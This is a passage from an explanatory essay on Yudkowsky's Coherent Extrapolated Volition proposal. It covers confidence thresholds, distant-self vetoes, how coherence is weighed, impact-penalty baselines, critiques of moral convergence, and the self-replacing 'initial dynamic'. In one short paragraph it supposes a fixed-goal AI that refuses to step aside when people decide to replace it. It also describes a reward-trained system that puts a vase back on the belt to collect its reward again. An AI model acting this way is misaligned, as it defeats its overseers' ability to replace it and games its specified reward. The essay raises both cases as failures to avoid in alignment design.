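Multiplying may also be stricter than Yudkowsky wanted. Even if the AI were certain about the cheesecake, encouraging people to eat it would score only 0.05, so no amount of evidence could be enough. His talk of weakening a wish suggests multiplication. But he also says that the AI should meet "much higher standards of predictability and coherence" before doing something to people that they can't understand, which suggests a standard that the AI could meet. Requiring 99% confidence for encouragement and 30% for protection would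 give the same results for the cheesecake, but it would also let a sufficiently confident AI do things to people for reasons they would never understand.

There are reasons to discount the 80% even though a probability already allows for uncertainty. One is that the AI's figure could be wrong, and nobody can check it by asking a being that doesn't exist. Another would apply even if the figure were right. Yudkowsky says he would want a comprehensible reason before turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition, because "Otherwise it is hard for me to remember why I care."

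The case leaves out the harm that protecting something can do. Keeping some cheesecakes around does almost none. But suppose the distant selves had an 80% chance of prizing the mosquitoes that carry malaria, again for no reason anyone could follow. With the invented numbers, the AI would stop people from wiping out the mosquitoes, and a great many children would die. Presumably the wishes of those children and their parents would outweigh those of the distant selves, since they are strong, clear and very close to ground zero. So the AI has to consider who would be harmed by heeding a warning, as well as how likely the warning is to be right.

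### How many bananas, and for whom

An 80% figure can also describe how many people agree rather than how confident the AI is. In the cheesecake case, the AI thinks there is a one-in-five chance that humanity's distant selves don't care about cheesecake. In Yudkowsky's population estimate, the AI is 99% sure that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something, so it is almost sure that about a fifth would not.

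A population can have little spread even when every person in it has a lot. Suppose each of a million people in a city has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, independently of the others. The AI can't predict whether a particular person will want one, but it can be over 99% sure that between 298,500 and 301,500 people will, so it would know roughly how many bananas to send to the city.

Yudkowsky thinks the AI may not need to know anybody very well, because he guesses people would want it to find something good enough across the whole range of things they might come to want, rather than the best possible decision for each person. If Fred hasn't decided whether to be a healer or a warrior, the AI can't plan his life, but it can treat his infected hand, because he would want that either way.

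The narrow range depends on the AI making different errors about different people. If it overestimates how patient everyone is, modelling a million more people repeats the mistake. A figure such as 99% must account for the chance that the AI is wrong about people in general, which is much harder to estimate than the chance that one person wants a banana.

### When the result is too chaotic

Spread and muddle together make up what Yudkowsky calls chaos. If there is too much chaos, he writes, a young Friendly AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or suspends itself, or goes through a controlled shutdown. If humanity's volition as a whole is too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants the attempt to "fail visibly and safely".

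The AI doesn't have to shut down if it can't predict one thing, such as pizza toppings. But if it can't find anything that people clearly want, it has nothing to do. Yudkowsky insists that the builders shouldn't then make it produce an answer anyway. He calls doing so "a huge no-no in FAI [Friendly AI] theory".

Yudkowsky allows the AI a small search. It could extrapolate until people's medium-distance wishes fit together without conflicting with "long-distance vetoes", which are warnings from their very distant selves. If that failed, it could try the steps in one other order, and if that failed too, it should give up. He limits the search so that the AI doesn't try hundreds of definitions of "want" until one happens to produce agreement.

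Arbital treats complete failure as a stronger sign of a design mistake. If the AI can't even find that people would rather not be turned into paperclips, its builders have probably defined volition in a silly way and should think again. Arbital also warns against revising the design a dozen times until it passes, because the version that passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were hidden. Yudkowsky's stop rule can also miss hidden flaws, because it catches an AI that detects its own confusion, and a badly designed AI might be confident and wrong.

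Calling a programmer has a drawback too. If people's wishes leave a question open and the AI asks a programmer to settle it, the programmer may decide by personal preference. The programmer could safely fix a fault in the extrapolation, but if the AI has correctly found that people don't agree, there is nothing to fix.

Stopping is also safe only if nobody is relying on the AI, which is a reasonable assumption for a young AI that its programmers are still testing. Even then, shutting down one project does not stop other AI projects.

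### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Some critics think this caution only mitigates a bad idea. Leibo and colleagues say that Yudkowsky spends much of the essay backing away from the scary implications of a hidden goal for humanity, mostly by adding caution where the goal is uncertain. They agree that caution is sensible but don't find the idea of a hidden goal useful. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) makes a similar criticism. It accepts that uncertainty restrains the AI from overconfidently pursuing specific aims, but argues that the proposal still gives precedence to the idealized volition, even if nobody can ever reach it, as something "true and deep" that people are trying to see more clearly.

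This is partly a misreading, because spread isn't just ignorance about an answer that already exists. Yudkowsky thinks it "quite unlikely that there is a grand unifying theory" of what people should want, and says they will have to find the answer by deciding, so he wants the AI to leave options open. The criticism fits his rule about "no" much better. People alive now can ignore distant selves who recommend cheesecake, but they may have to stop something when distant selves object to it, even if they don't understand why.

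Yudkowsky wants the objection to have that power because people may be doing something terrible without noticing. He hopes the AI will extrapolate far enough to reach the "gasp of horrified realization" when people see that some common practice was a crime, as they eventually did with slavery.

However, a preference for "no" doesn't reliably favour the reformers. Suppose the AI had started up in the United States in 1800. If it treated slavery as something to prevent, a warning from future selves would carry a lot of weight. But slaveholders would say "no" to abolition, and their objection would be at ground zero. If the AI instead treated abolition as a big change to the world and the slaveholders' objection as a warning, its caution would help keep slavery going.

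In that case, the AI would also have to count the enslaved people, whose wish to be free was as close to ground zero as the slaveholders' wish to own them. The rule gets a harder test when the victims aren't in the extrapolation base. Yudkowsky suggests that keeping chimpanzees in cages may turn out to be a crime, but chimpanzees aren't in the base, so perhaps only a distant human self would object. The rule works well here, because the objection is narrow and people would lose little by opening the cages.

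Other items on his list don't fit the division between yes and no. One is sending children to school, which the AI could prevent only by upending the lives of most families in the world. Another is "not knowing the basic laws of physics", which the AI could prevent only by teaching people physics, so saying "no" to ignorance also means saying "yes" to teaching billions of people. Yudkowsky also worried that these rules might hold back large improvements, and he soon stopped treating them as a fixed part of the AI's starting design.

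### Prevention compared with what

To say that the AI prevented something, you need an idea of what would have happened otherwise. Researchers who try to stop AI systems from causing side effects have the same problem, and they have written it down more exactly. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use a formula like this, slightly simplified:

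R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here *s* is the state of the world, and R_spec is the reward that the designers specified for the task. The baseline *b* is the state that counts as normal, *d* measures how far the world has moved from it, and λ sets how heavily to penalize that distance. A high λ makes the system very cautious. These penalties are for systems that learn from rewards. Yudkowsky didn't propose such a penalty, but his rule also needs something like *b*.

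One choice of baseline is the world as it was when the system started. In a test environment described in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), a system with no penalty did well, but a penalty measured from the starting state made it interfere with changes it hadn't caused. *Low impact agency* (2023) explains that other people and natural processes also change the world, so the system has a reason to force everything back to how it was. An AI that started in 1800 with this baseline would have a reason to stop people from abolishing slavery.

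Another baseline is the world as it would be if the system had never done anything. That lets people carry out their own reforms, but it can make the system undo its own good work. In an example that Lindner and colleagues discuss, the designers reward a system for taking a vase off a conveyor belt so that the vase won't fall and break. The system collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the system had never done anything.

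The designers can avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Then the system has no reason to put the vase back. But doing nothing isn't always harmless. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a system driving a car on a highway. Similarly, if an AI had provided a city's medicine for ten years, stopping would count as doing nothing, and people would die.

Chaos makes the choice harder still. In a world where small causes have large effects, almost anything the system does will lead to a future very different from the baseline. Lindner and colleagues point out that a system with a heavy penalty for this difference will then do nothing, while one with a light penalty may do real damage. Better prediction makes the paralysis worse, because the system can foresee more differences. It has to know which of them people would mind. Changing next month's weather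 by moving around usually doesn't matter, but causing a hurricane does.

Yudkowsky's AI has some advantage here, since its job is to work out what people would mind. It could ignore the weather but take the hurricane into account, because nearly everyone's extrapolated volition would. It could also ask which baseline people would want it to use. But it would have to answer that question before it knew how much agreement the answer needed, because the baseline determines what counts as a change and what counts as leaving things alone.

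## Sixty per cent against ten per cent: when many people's wishes cohere

Once the AI has estimated what each person would want, it has to work out which wishes people share. Yudkowsky calls this agreement coherence. A wish is coherent if many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree on it, those people are neither muddled nor unpredictable about it, and no strong disagreement counters it.

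Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a "minor, muddled preference" of 60%, in Yudkowsky's example.

### A weak majority and a strong minority

Yudkowsky doesn't say what the two groups disagree about, so suppose it is language. Sixty per cent of people would slightly like everyone to speak the same language, but would also miss the old ones. Another ten per cent speak small languages and would strongly want people to go on speaking them. The remaining thirty per cent don't care.

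Coherence increases as more people actively agree, and as they support the wish with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people actively disagree, although muddled opposition counts for less. If 60% want something, 10% oppose it and 30% don't care, the 30% don't affect coherence.

The essay gives no formula for this. The example below uses invented numbers and multiplies each group's share of the population by the strength and clarity of its wish.

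| What the group wants | Share (%) | Strength | Clarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language for everyone | 60 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Small languages kept alive | 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |

The minority outweighs the majority, but that doesn't mean that it gets what it wants. Yudkowsky adds that it "should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence". Suppose that opposition counts double. The plan for one language then has a weight of 6 in favour and 18 against. A plan to make people keep the small languages alive has 9 in favour and 12 against. Neither plan passes, so the AI leaves languages alone. (This isn't quite neutral, because many small languages are dying out anyway.)

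Strength is the hardest number to justify. Two people may both say they want something very much, but there is no obvious unit for comparing how strongly they want it. An AI that measured emotion would give more influence to excitable people. Yudkowsky's mention of settled philosophy means a calm conviction can also count as strong, but he doesn't say how to compare it with a passionate one.

Another approach is to give everyone the same limited amount of influence. Arbital refers to Bostrom's parliament, in which a member who cares a lot about one decision can use much of its influence on it. A member who felt strongly about everything would have less to use on each decision. How well this works depends on what happens if the members fail to agree, which a later case covers.

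Arbital uses this idea to reassure vegans. They shouldn't need to seize control of the AI to protect animals, because most people probably wouldn't gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence. A small group that strongly objected should therefore be able to prevent the harm. The argument relies on the majority not caring very much, so it would be less reassuring if many people valued hunting or animal sacrifice for its own sake.

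### When facts and thinking help

Yudkowsky thinks people's extrapolated wishes would agree more than their present ones, partly because many disagreements come from factual mistakes or poor reasoning. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher Will MacAskill accept this up to a point in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about whether people would come to agree on what makes the future good. For example, two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

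But *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), which discusses how AI should handle contested values, notes that some disagreements are partly about which facts matter. Suppose both people learn that legalizing euthanasia would spare ten thousand people a painful death, but would also lead fifty people to choose death because they felt like a burden. They would still disagree about the law if one thought the fifty settled the question and the other thought the ten thousand did.

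Learning more can also destroy agreement. Fred's neighbours on the Islets may all want the same things because they all believe in celestial beings of pure energy. Once they learn that the beings are a myth, some may turn to another religion, while others give up religion and quarrel about what should replace it.

Better reasoning has similar limits. It should remove what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "transparent" errors, which a person recognizes once someone points them out. Two people who share principles and disagree only because one of them made such an error will end up agreeing. If their principles differ, correcting the errors may only clarify how much they disagree.

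Thinking can still reduce conflict between people who never come to share values. Suppose two people both want box B. After thinking about why, one realizes that she wants the diamond inside, and the other that he wants the box itself, because his grandfather carved it. Both can now have what they want. More generally, *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that when rational agents can refine their values at a reasonable cost, doing so can turn a conflict in which one side's gain is the other's loss into one where both can gain. It also widens the range of possible bargains, so that each side can expect to do better.

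This helps Yudkowsky, since he wants wishes that "cohere rather than interfere", and wishes can stop interfering without becoming the same. But the theorems are about bargains between agents who keep wanting different things. They don't show that people would come to agree about, for example, how to treat animals.

### Gandhi, King and the laser

Yudkowsky's other reason for expecting agreement is that kind wishes add up, whereas hateful ones tend to cancel out. Israelis hate Palestinians, he writes, and Palestinians hate Israelis. He says the same of Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, and of India and Pakistan. But Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other, "coherent like the photons in a laser". (Any number of photons can share the same state, while particles such as electrons can't, and he compares hatred to the second kind.)

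Yudkowsky is talking more about the direction of people's wishes than about how many people are kind. Suppose each of these six groups puts nine-tenths of its feeling into wishing harm on its rival and one-tenth into wishing everyone well. Only one group holds each hostile wish, and the target strongly opposes it. All six groups share the goodwill, and nobody has much reason to oppose it. Goodwill could therefore be the only coherent wish, even though people feel nine times as much hatred.

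This depends on people hating different targets. If most of the world dislikes the same small group, hatred adds up just as love does. With the invented numbers above, a mild and muddled dislike shared by 60% of people has a weight of 6. A group that makes up 1% of humanity and objects as strongly and clearly as possible has a weight of only 1, or 2 if opposition counts double, so the rule that protected the 10% doesn't protect this group. Yudkowsky has to hope that people would lose this dislike if they knew more and were more the people they wished they were. A later case covers what happens if they don't.

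People who love everyone can also want conflicting things. Two missionaries may both love everyone and want to save them by converting them to different religions, so their shared goodwill doesn't make their plans cohere. King faced a similar conflict while he was alive. Few people object to loving everyone, but millions of Americans strongly objected to ending segregation, and Gandhi and King were both assassinated. Most Americans have since come to share King's view of segregation, which is the sort of change Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to find.

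Moorhouse and MacAskill are wary of reading too much into such changes, because the spread of liberal values may have depended on who became powerful. They suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had happened in China, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. People raised with modern values will naturally see a trend towards those values as progress.

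### Ten metres and a hundred miles

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that further reflection would make most people agree about ethics, for several reasons.

People who disagree about what is ultimately good can still agree about health, wealth and freedom, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want to cure diseases. If technology could give each of them exactly what they valued, the one who values pleasure might aim for undifferentiated bliss, but the other might think a person in that state had almost no desires left to satisfy.

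Some agreement also results from pressure. The US government pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, and in 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. An imagined society could produce the same kind of agreement.

Their third reason is that longer reflection can leave people further apart. Two people who start in the same place and each walk ten metres must still be close together, but after a hundred miles in slightly different directions they will be far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill picture moral reflection as partly a random walk, with everyone starting from about the same spot. In a purely random walk, the typical distance between two walkers grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after a hundred times as many steps they would be about ten times as far apart. They would stay close only if something kept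 pulling them towards the same place.

This conflicts with Yudkowsky's plan for the AI to look for agreement by extrapolating until people's medium-distance wishes cohere. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, extrapolating farther could make the wishes cohere less. Shared human emotions might keep people's wishes from diverging, but neither side has much evidence.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that reflection involves choices, which they call "free parameters". People have to decide how to resolve contradictions in what they want, how much to trust their intuitions against a simple theory, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far from their present views they are willing to go. Yudkowsky leaves most of these choices to the person. This respects Fred's judgment, but Fred and Steve would then reflect in different ways, which gives them another reason to disagree.

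Yudkowsky didn't expect everyone to end up with the same moral theory, although the extrapolation would find one if some argument for it could persuade every open-minded person. Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask for more agreement than he needs. They want to know whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of what could be valuable in the future. They think even two classical utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, might not, because the two could disagree about which experiences are best and what sorts of minds should have them.

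### Emergency first aid

Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that people need to agree on only a few things. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) says the proposal would neither require nor produce complete agreement on all issues, and notes that people already live with different preferences without conflict. Arbital makes the same point by contrasting paperclips with pizza toppings.

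In Yudkowsky's terms, people who want only "emergency first aid" want the AI to satisfice (find something good enough) rather than maximize (find the best). Suppose there is a 60% chance that people would come to want one kind of future and a 40% chance that they would want another. The scores below are invented.

| Plan | Score if people want the first future | Score if people want the second | Average |
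|---|---|---|---|
| Build exactly the first future | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Keep people safe and leave both open | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An AI that maximized the average would build the first future. An AI that required a score of at least 4, whatever people came to want, would keep both futures open. The result depends on the minimum. At 6, neither plan would qualify, and the AI would have nothing to do. Yudkowsky doesn't say how to set the minimum. He also presents satisficing as a guess about what people would want, so an AI that found they wanted the best possible future might maximize instead.

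Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would fully converge, but they give some support to this more modest version. They imagine two moral views, each with a list of improvements to the world in order of priority. Both lists might begin with curing the easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty. Far down the lists, agreement ends at a fork, where the best future on one view rules out the best future on the other. First aid belongs near the top of both lists, but there is a danger that an early action might settle the fork without anyone noticing, for example by deciding what kinds of minds people can create.

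The minimum standard that Kazeev and Phan propose is another candidate for a small common core. They compare it to the philosopher John Rawls's "primary goods", things that people have reason to want whatever else they want. But the standard wouldn't determine which emergencies the AI should treat.

### Is there a common core at all?

Leibo and colleagues doubt that it is useful to look for even a small core. They follow the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who distinguishes a "thin" morality that different cultures might share from the "thick" morality of a particular culture, with all its local detail. On their account, people learn the whole thick morality at once, rather than starting with a thin core and adding their culture to it. People can't easily tell which parts other cultures share, and they feel violations of the local parts just as strongly.

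This seems a better objection to writing the core down than to having an AI estimate it. People wouldn't need to know which of their values are widely shared, because the AI would compare their wishes and find the overlap. A person might care as much about how their family buries the dead as about not being killed, but the AI would find that only the second wish is nearly universal.

Leibo and colleagues also argue that even preventing AI from killing everyone is a controversial goal. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, but people disagree about whether to spend money on this danger or on, for example, caring for the sick. Leibo and colleagues see this as a dispute about who gets resources now. Knowing more could settle the part of the dispute that concerns how likely the danger is. The rest would remain, because a superintelligence also has limited resources, and protecting people in one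 way leaves less for something else.

One reader, commenting on Arbital's page, argues that after the emergency there may soon be plenty for everyone if people only want to live happy, normal lives. But many people also have wishes about the world as a whole, and these nearly always conflict because each uses up resources. One person may want every star system left untouched, and another may want them all full of people. The AI can't give both of them what they want, as it can when people choose different pizza toppings.

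Moorhouse and MacAskill think people could deal with much of this by trading. In their example, people with ordinary moral views get the Milky Way, and a smaller group that wants as much total wellbeing as possible gets the other galaxies we can reach. Each side might then get nearly everything it wants. Leibo and colleagues, who would rely on courts and similar institutions, stress that the losing side must have reasons to stay in the society. The 2004 proposal could accommodate either trade or such institutions, provided the AI's first aid keeps people safe and free enough to use them.

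Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to avoid harm and also help people flourish. They count Yudkowsky's proposal as a precursor, but they don't assume that human flourishing "can necessarily be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint". They would rather have many AI systems, serving people and communities who choose different goals for them, than rely on one overall extrapolation.

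Yudkowsky doesn't assume a single endpoint either. The bigger difference is consent. Laukkonen and colleagues would let a person authorize an AI to help them live up to their higher goals, and they object to anyone else defining those goals. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI estimates what people would authorize. This estimate can include people who have never heard of AI, such as Fred, but it doesn't let them refuse.

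Laukkonen and colleagues agree that it is easier to say what an AI shouldn't do than to define flourishing, but warn that lists of harms contain values that people overlook. An AI company may train its system to refuse to explain how to build a bomb but let it help run a factory farm more efficiently. Many people would call the first harmful and never consider whether the second is. An AI looking for humanity's shared objections could make the same mistake if it went by what people say now, which is why Yudkowsky wants it to extrapolate their wishes first.

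### When the group goes round in circles

A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose three equal groups of people rank pizza toppings like this:

- The first prefers onions to pineapple, and pineapple to mushrooms.
- The second prefers pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions.
- The third prefers mushrooms to onions, and onions to pineapple.

Two-thirds of the group prefer onions to pineapple, two-thirds prefer pineapple to mushrooms, and two-thirds prefer mushrooms to onions. Condorcet discovered this problem too. Arbital describes the same circle in a single person's preferences, but here each person's preferences are consistent, so better thinking wouldn't necessarily remove the circle.

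If an AI chose by majority vote, the topping would depend on the order of its questions. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by weighing how strongly people feel and requiring more than a bare majority. If everyone feels equally strongly, no topping wins, and the AI leaves them to order their own.

Leaving people alone works less well if they have to share. An example on Arbital has two people ask for juice when you can bring only one kind. You should look for a juice that isn't poisonous and that both like. If there isn't one, you find a juice that one likes and the other doesn't much mind, and flip a coin to decide who gets their way. This goes further than the 2004 rule, because you act even though the two people don't agree on a juice. It seems right here, since both would rather have the wrong juice than none. For decisions that can't be undone, such as what to do with a galaxy, the AI would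 need better evidence that people would accept a coin toss.

### Looking for a definition of "want"

If the AI finds that people share no clear wishes, the builders mustn't force an answer. Yudkowsky compares forcing one to "fighting alligators instead of draining the swamp", because the builders would be resolving the disagreement by forgetting why they asked what people wanted.

He does allow the small search described earlier, because "want" has more than one reasonable meaning, but he sets five conditions:

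1. The search looks only for coherence. It can't prefer a definition because of what people turn out to want under it.
2. It covers only a small number of definitions.
3. It satisfices, so it accepts a definition that produces enough agreement and doesn't go on looking for the one that produces the most.
4. The procedure for extrapolating people doesn't create agreement where none exists.
5. A Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome before launch, checks that the answer makes sense.

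The second condition limits accidental agreement. If each bad definition independently has a 5% chance of producing it, the chance that at least one appears to work is about 10% when the AI tries two and about 64% when it tries twenty.

Yudkowsky's search is larger than it appears. It covers only two orders of steps, but it also varies how far to extrapolate, which could have hundreds of settings. Neighbouring settings would probably give similar results, so this isn't as bad as hundreds of separate attempts.

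The first condition stops the programmers from choosing a result they like, but it may favour definitions that make people too similar. If the AI imagined everyone taking the same course from the same teacher, or having the same powerful mind, their wishes would probably cohere well. The fourth condition is supposed to exclude such definitions. But teaching people the same facts is part of "knew more", and the essay doesn't say when this starts to create agreement instead of finding it.

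## Writing its own successor: the initial dynamic

Yudkowsky calls the procedure the builders write the "initial dynamic". Its definition of "want" doesn't have to be perfect, because he intends it only as a way of asking people for a better one. Once the initial dynamic works well enough, the AI uses it to estimate what procedure people would want, then rewrites or replaces itself to match. He calls this renormalization.

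Yudkowsky broadens the question from what procedure for extrapolating volition we would want to what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. The broadest version is an instruction, "Write a piece of code that humanity wants to run", which allows answers that involve no extrapolation. People's extrapolated volitions might produce a different superintelligence, a legislative procedure, a constitution or even a god. People might also want no AI at all, for example because they wouldn't want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them, in which case the AI shuts itself down.

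The initial dynamic is a bit like an interim government that holds an election and then steps down. It can govern fairly badly as long as it counts the votes honestly. The AI's job is harder because it must work out how billions of people would vote after years of education they never had. Yudkowsky accepts that this needs a good start: "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." But the builders could tinker with the initial dynamic for years, and the AI could make obvious improvements to it before trying to rewrite it completely.

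Yudkowsky compares the initial dynamic, which would write its own successor, to an AI that is just smart enough to improve its own code. The comparison omits that programmers can test whether a rewritten AI has become smarter by giving it problems with known answers. There are no known answers about what people want, so the AI can only judge a new definition of "want" by its old one.

### The last two clauses, in order

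The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" covers which parts of a person to count, and "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" covers replacing the whole procedure. The AI has to apply them in that order, so Fred leaves out his hatred of Steve before he helps to choose the next AI. The AI then rewrites itself according to what people's choices have in common, and the new version may apply both clauses again.

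If the AI asked the questions in the opposite order, a Fred who still hated Steve would help choose the next AI, and he might choose one that treats hatred as a good reason to kill. The AI would then have counted Fred's hatred before asking whether he wanted it counted.

Yudkowsky treats both clauses as cases of one requirement, that the AI be "consistent under reflection". Roughly, this means that if the AI examined its own design by its own standards, it would find nothing it should change. He lists the clause about desires separately only because the AI has to settle it earlier.

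### What people would decide

In June 2004 Michael Roy Ames, the SL4 reader who took the volition to be data that the AI looks up, also found it confusing to talk about a volition "doing" something. Yudkowsky agreed that his wording was confusing, but replied that the AI should ask what extrapolated humankind would decide, not what it would want, and that wanting is a special case of deciding.

The difference between giving an AI a fixed goal and having it approximate people's decisions matters most when people would decide to get rid of the AI. If the fixed goal were to satisfy as many human wishes as possible, and people would prefer a constitution and a much weaker machine, the AI should refuse to make way, because the weaker machine would satisfy fewer wishes. An AI that approximates people's decisions would step aside, because they would decide that it should.

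Another participant, Mitchell Porter, worried about how to choose between different ways of representing what people want. The usual one is expected utility, which scores outcomes and weights each score by its probability. Some versions allow infinite scores, which make a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinitely good outcome worth more than the certainty of curing every disease. If the programmers chose such a version, an AI that asked only what people wanted most would put all its resources into that tiny chance. An AI that asked what people would decide could also ask whether they would use infinite scores.

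Yudkowsky supports this by going back to the original mathematics of expected utility. There, anyone whose decisions satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if they were maximizing a set of scores, so you can work out what they want from what they decide. Human decisions don't satisfy these conditions, so an AI that started from scores would begin by misdescribing the people it was asking.

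Asking what humankind would decide still requires a prior choice, though. Six billion people can decide by majority, by unanimous agreement, or each for themselves, and the AI needs one of these rules before it can work out which rule people would choose.

### Starting with everyone, or with each person

Yudkowsky considers an AI that would give each person their own wish. No majority could then overrule anyone, and people who wanted to follow the majority could choose to. He thinks this might be a good system to end up with but a bad one to start with.

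His reason is that you can get from a collective system to an individual one, but not back. If the AI starts with what humanity's wishes share, and people turn out to want everyone to run their own life, the AI can set that up. If the programmers start with separate wishes instead, they must write rules for what happens when Fred's wish affects Steve. No individual wish can rewrite those rules, so any mistake in them is permanent.

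The programmers would also have to decide who counts as an individual. If the initial dynamic is collective, they can begin with the billions of people now alive and let the majority's volition determine, at the next renormalization, whether chimpanzees should become citizens.

A defender of the individual start could add a way to change the rules, such as a unanimous vote, but that would make it a collective system with a very demanding voting rule. Private agreements wouldn't be enough either, because they bind only the people who make them. If Fred raised his children somewhere that nobody else could enter, any rules that everyone else agreed on for raising children wouldn't apply to him.

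This is a good argument that a collective start can lead to more kinds of system, but it doesn't show that people would reach the individual system if that were the best one. The majority might choose a collective system and make it impossible to leave, which would close off the individual option.

### Infants

Yudkowsky uses a six-month-old baby to show what could go wrong with an individual start. An adult's wish to stay human is somewhere in the adult's mind, so an AI that extrapolates the adult can find it. The idea that a baby should become an adult human is in its parents' minds and, in a sense, in its genes, but Yudkowsky doesn't think it is in the baby's own mind.

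An AI that followed only the baby's extrapolated volition might therefore give it more knowledge and a faster mind without ever making it a grown-up person. Yudkowsky calls the result a "super-infant". The parents' grief would count only if something in the baby's own extrapolated volition made it count. He has a similar worry about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might lack the wish to be rescued in the sense most others would mean.

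He thinks this would be following philosophy "off a cliff", but he doesn't claim to be certain. Perhaps people in the thirty-second century, used to far stranger minds, would ask what is wrong with super-infants. Or humanity might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require any mind outside it to grow into it, much as a six-year-old has to become an eighteen-year-old before deciding where to go next. He leaves open whether an adult could then choose to go back to having a six-year-old's mind.

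He argues that an individual start would settle all of this before anybody had considered it. With a collective start, people's extrapolated volitions can protect infants and can correct him "with no harm done" if he is wrong about super-infants.

That last part seems too optimistic. If the thirty-second century is right, the babies who had to grow up in the meantime lost something, even if the rules changed later. The collective start isn't neutral about them, either. The extrapolation base includes every living human, so the AI would have to extrapolate the babies too, and the essay doesn't explain how. Children under one are roughly 2% of humanity, so their strange wishes would hardly affect a shared result, and adults would decide nearly everything about them. Most people would probably accept that, since adults already make those decisions.

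### The libertarian objection

Adults who don't want the majority to decide for them have a stronger complaint. Christian Rovner, the reader who had asked how the AI would extrapolate people, was uncomfortable with a passage in which Yudkowsky imagines later finding himself among the 5% of people whose philosophies work out to pure libertarianism. Yudkowsky would then have thrown away his one chance to free humanity. He writes "the hell with it" and adds that this would still be better than being dead.

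During the exchange, Rovner realized that he was a pure libertarian and that he was worried about an AI coercing individuals. Yudkowsky asked whether he would want a small minority's idea of an absolute right to have power over him if he didn't share it. Rovner replied that he wanted the minority to have power only over themselves. Yudkowsky answered that this already meant choosing the individual system and building it in from the start. When Rovner said that libertarianism means not imposing your will on others, Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind.

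A libertarian needn't accept this, because forbidding people to coerce one another isn't the same as coercing them, just as a law against theft doesn't steal from thieves. A vote on whether to allow coercion isn't neutral either, because the majority may vote to coerce people who never agreed to the vote. Yudkowsky partly concedes this, saying that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a system that allows coercion, even given his own argument.

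So his case rests on uncertainty and on the claim that an individual start could lead to a collective system but not the reverse. If that claim holds, he says, he would support the individual start. This makes sense for someone who doesn't know which is right, but it gives little comfort to someone who does, or thinks they do. Rovner said he thought he understood, but it still felt uncomfortable.

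Yudkowsky also refused to reassure him by writing a list of protected rights into the first version. This decision matters more in a later case, where the majority is selfish.

### The correction after two days

The essay opens with a joke that it should stay current until late June 2004, when Yudkowsky planned to have an unexpected insight. An added note reads, "Actually, it took two days."

He had been confusing two purposes. One was the first step, which asks people what they want in its place. The other was what he calls a Nice Place to Live, a lasting world that people's extrapolated volitions would run. He thinks coherent extrapolated volition would work reasonably well as such a world if it had some extra rules:

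- The AI should set a few background rules for everyone and not optimize the details of individual lives. By a background rule he means something like a law of nature. One that we live under now is that people age, get sicker and die, and he would like the opposite.
- People should be able to see how the rules work, so that they can predict and manipulate their world.
- There should be few enough rules for a person to learn them all in a reasonable time.

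These are attractive rules, but Yudkowsky wanted to keep them out of the initial dynamic. He gives seven reasons:

- They are complicated, so they make the AI harder to build.
- They are guesses, so they add ways to be wrong.
- They are only means to an end.
- They matter only if people want to live inside their own volition, and people may prefer to live somewhere else.
- A decent initial dynamic should be able to work them out. He treats this as a design requirement.
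- They tend to be one-way, meaning that it is harder to remove them later than to add them.
- They are too much fun to speculate about.

If the AI couldn't work out that people want to understand the world they live in, something would be badly wrong with its extrapolation, and writing the rule in by hand would hide the fault. The most general reason not to write in such rules is that they may be irreversible. Yudkowsky writes that "Initial dynamics should not start out having already taken one-way steps," and he objects to starting with an individual for the same reason.

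He then noticed that it applied to his own rules on coherence and influence. Suppose the initial dynamic can't change anything unless 90% of people's extrapolated volitions agree. If 85% would prefer a lower threshold, they can't have it, because changing the threshold also takes 90%. Compromise causes a similar problem. If some people want to abolish compromise and others want to keep it, any compromise between them keeps some of it.

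Yudkowsky concluded that a "sufficiently strong win" might have to be enough to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely. The coherence and influence rules became part of the Nice Place to Live, and could appear in the initial dynamic only if they didn't make it too hard to replace.

The protections in the earlier cases are therefore not guaranteed. People may or may not choose a world in which a strong minority can block a mild majority and distant selves can say "no" more easily than "yes". Choosing its replacement is the AI's biggest decision, yet that choice might get weaker protection than a minor decision about cheesecake. Yudkowsky accepted this because the alternative was to be stuck with whatever the programmers wrote. He left the correction in to show that he was still working on the problem, and added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

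### More than one stable answer

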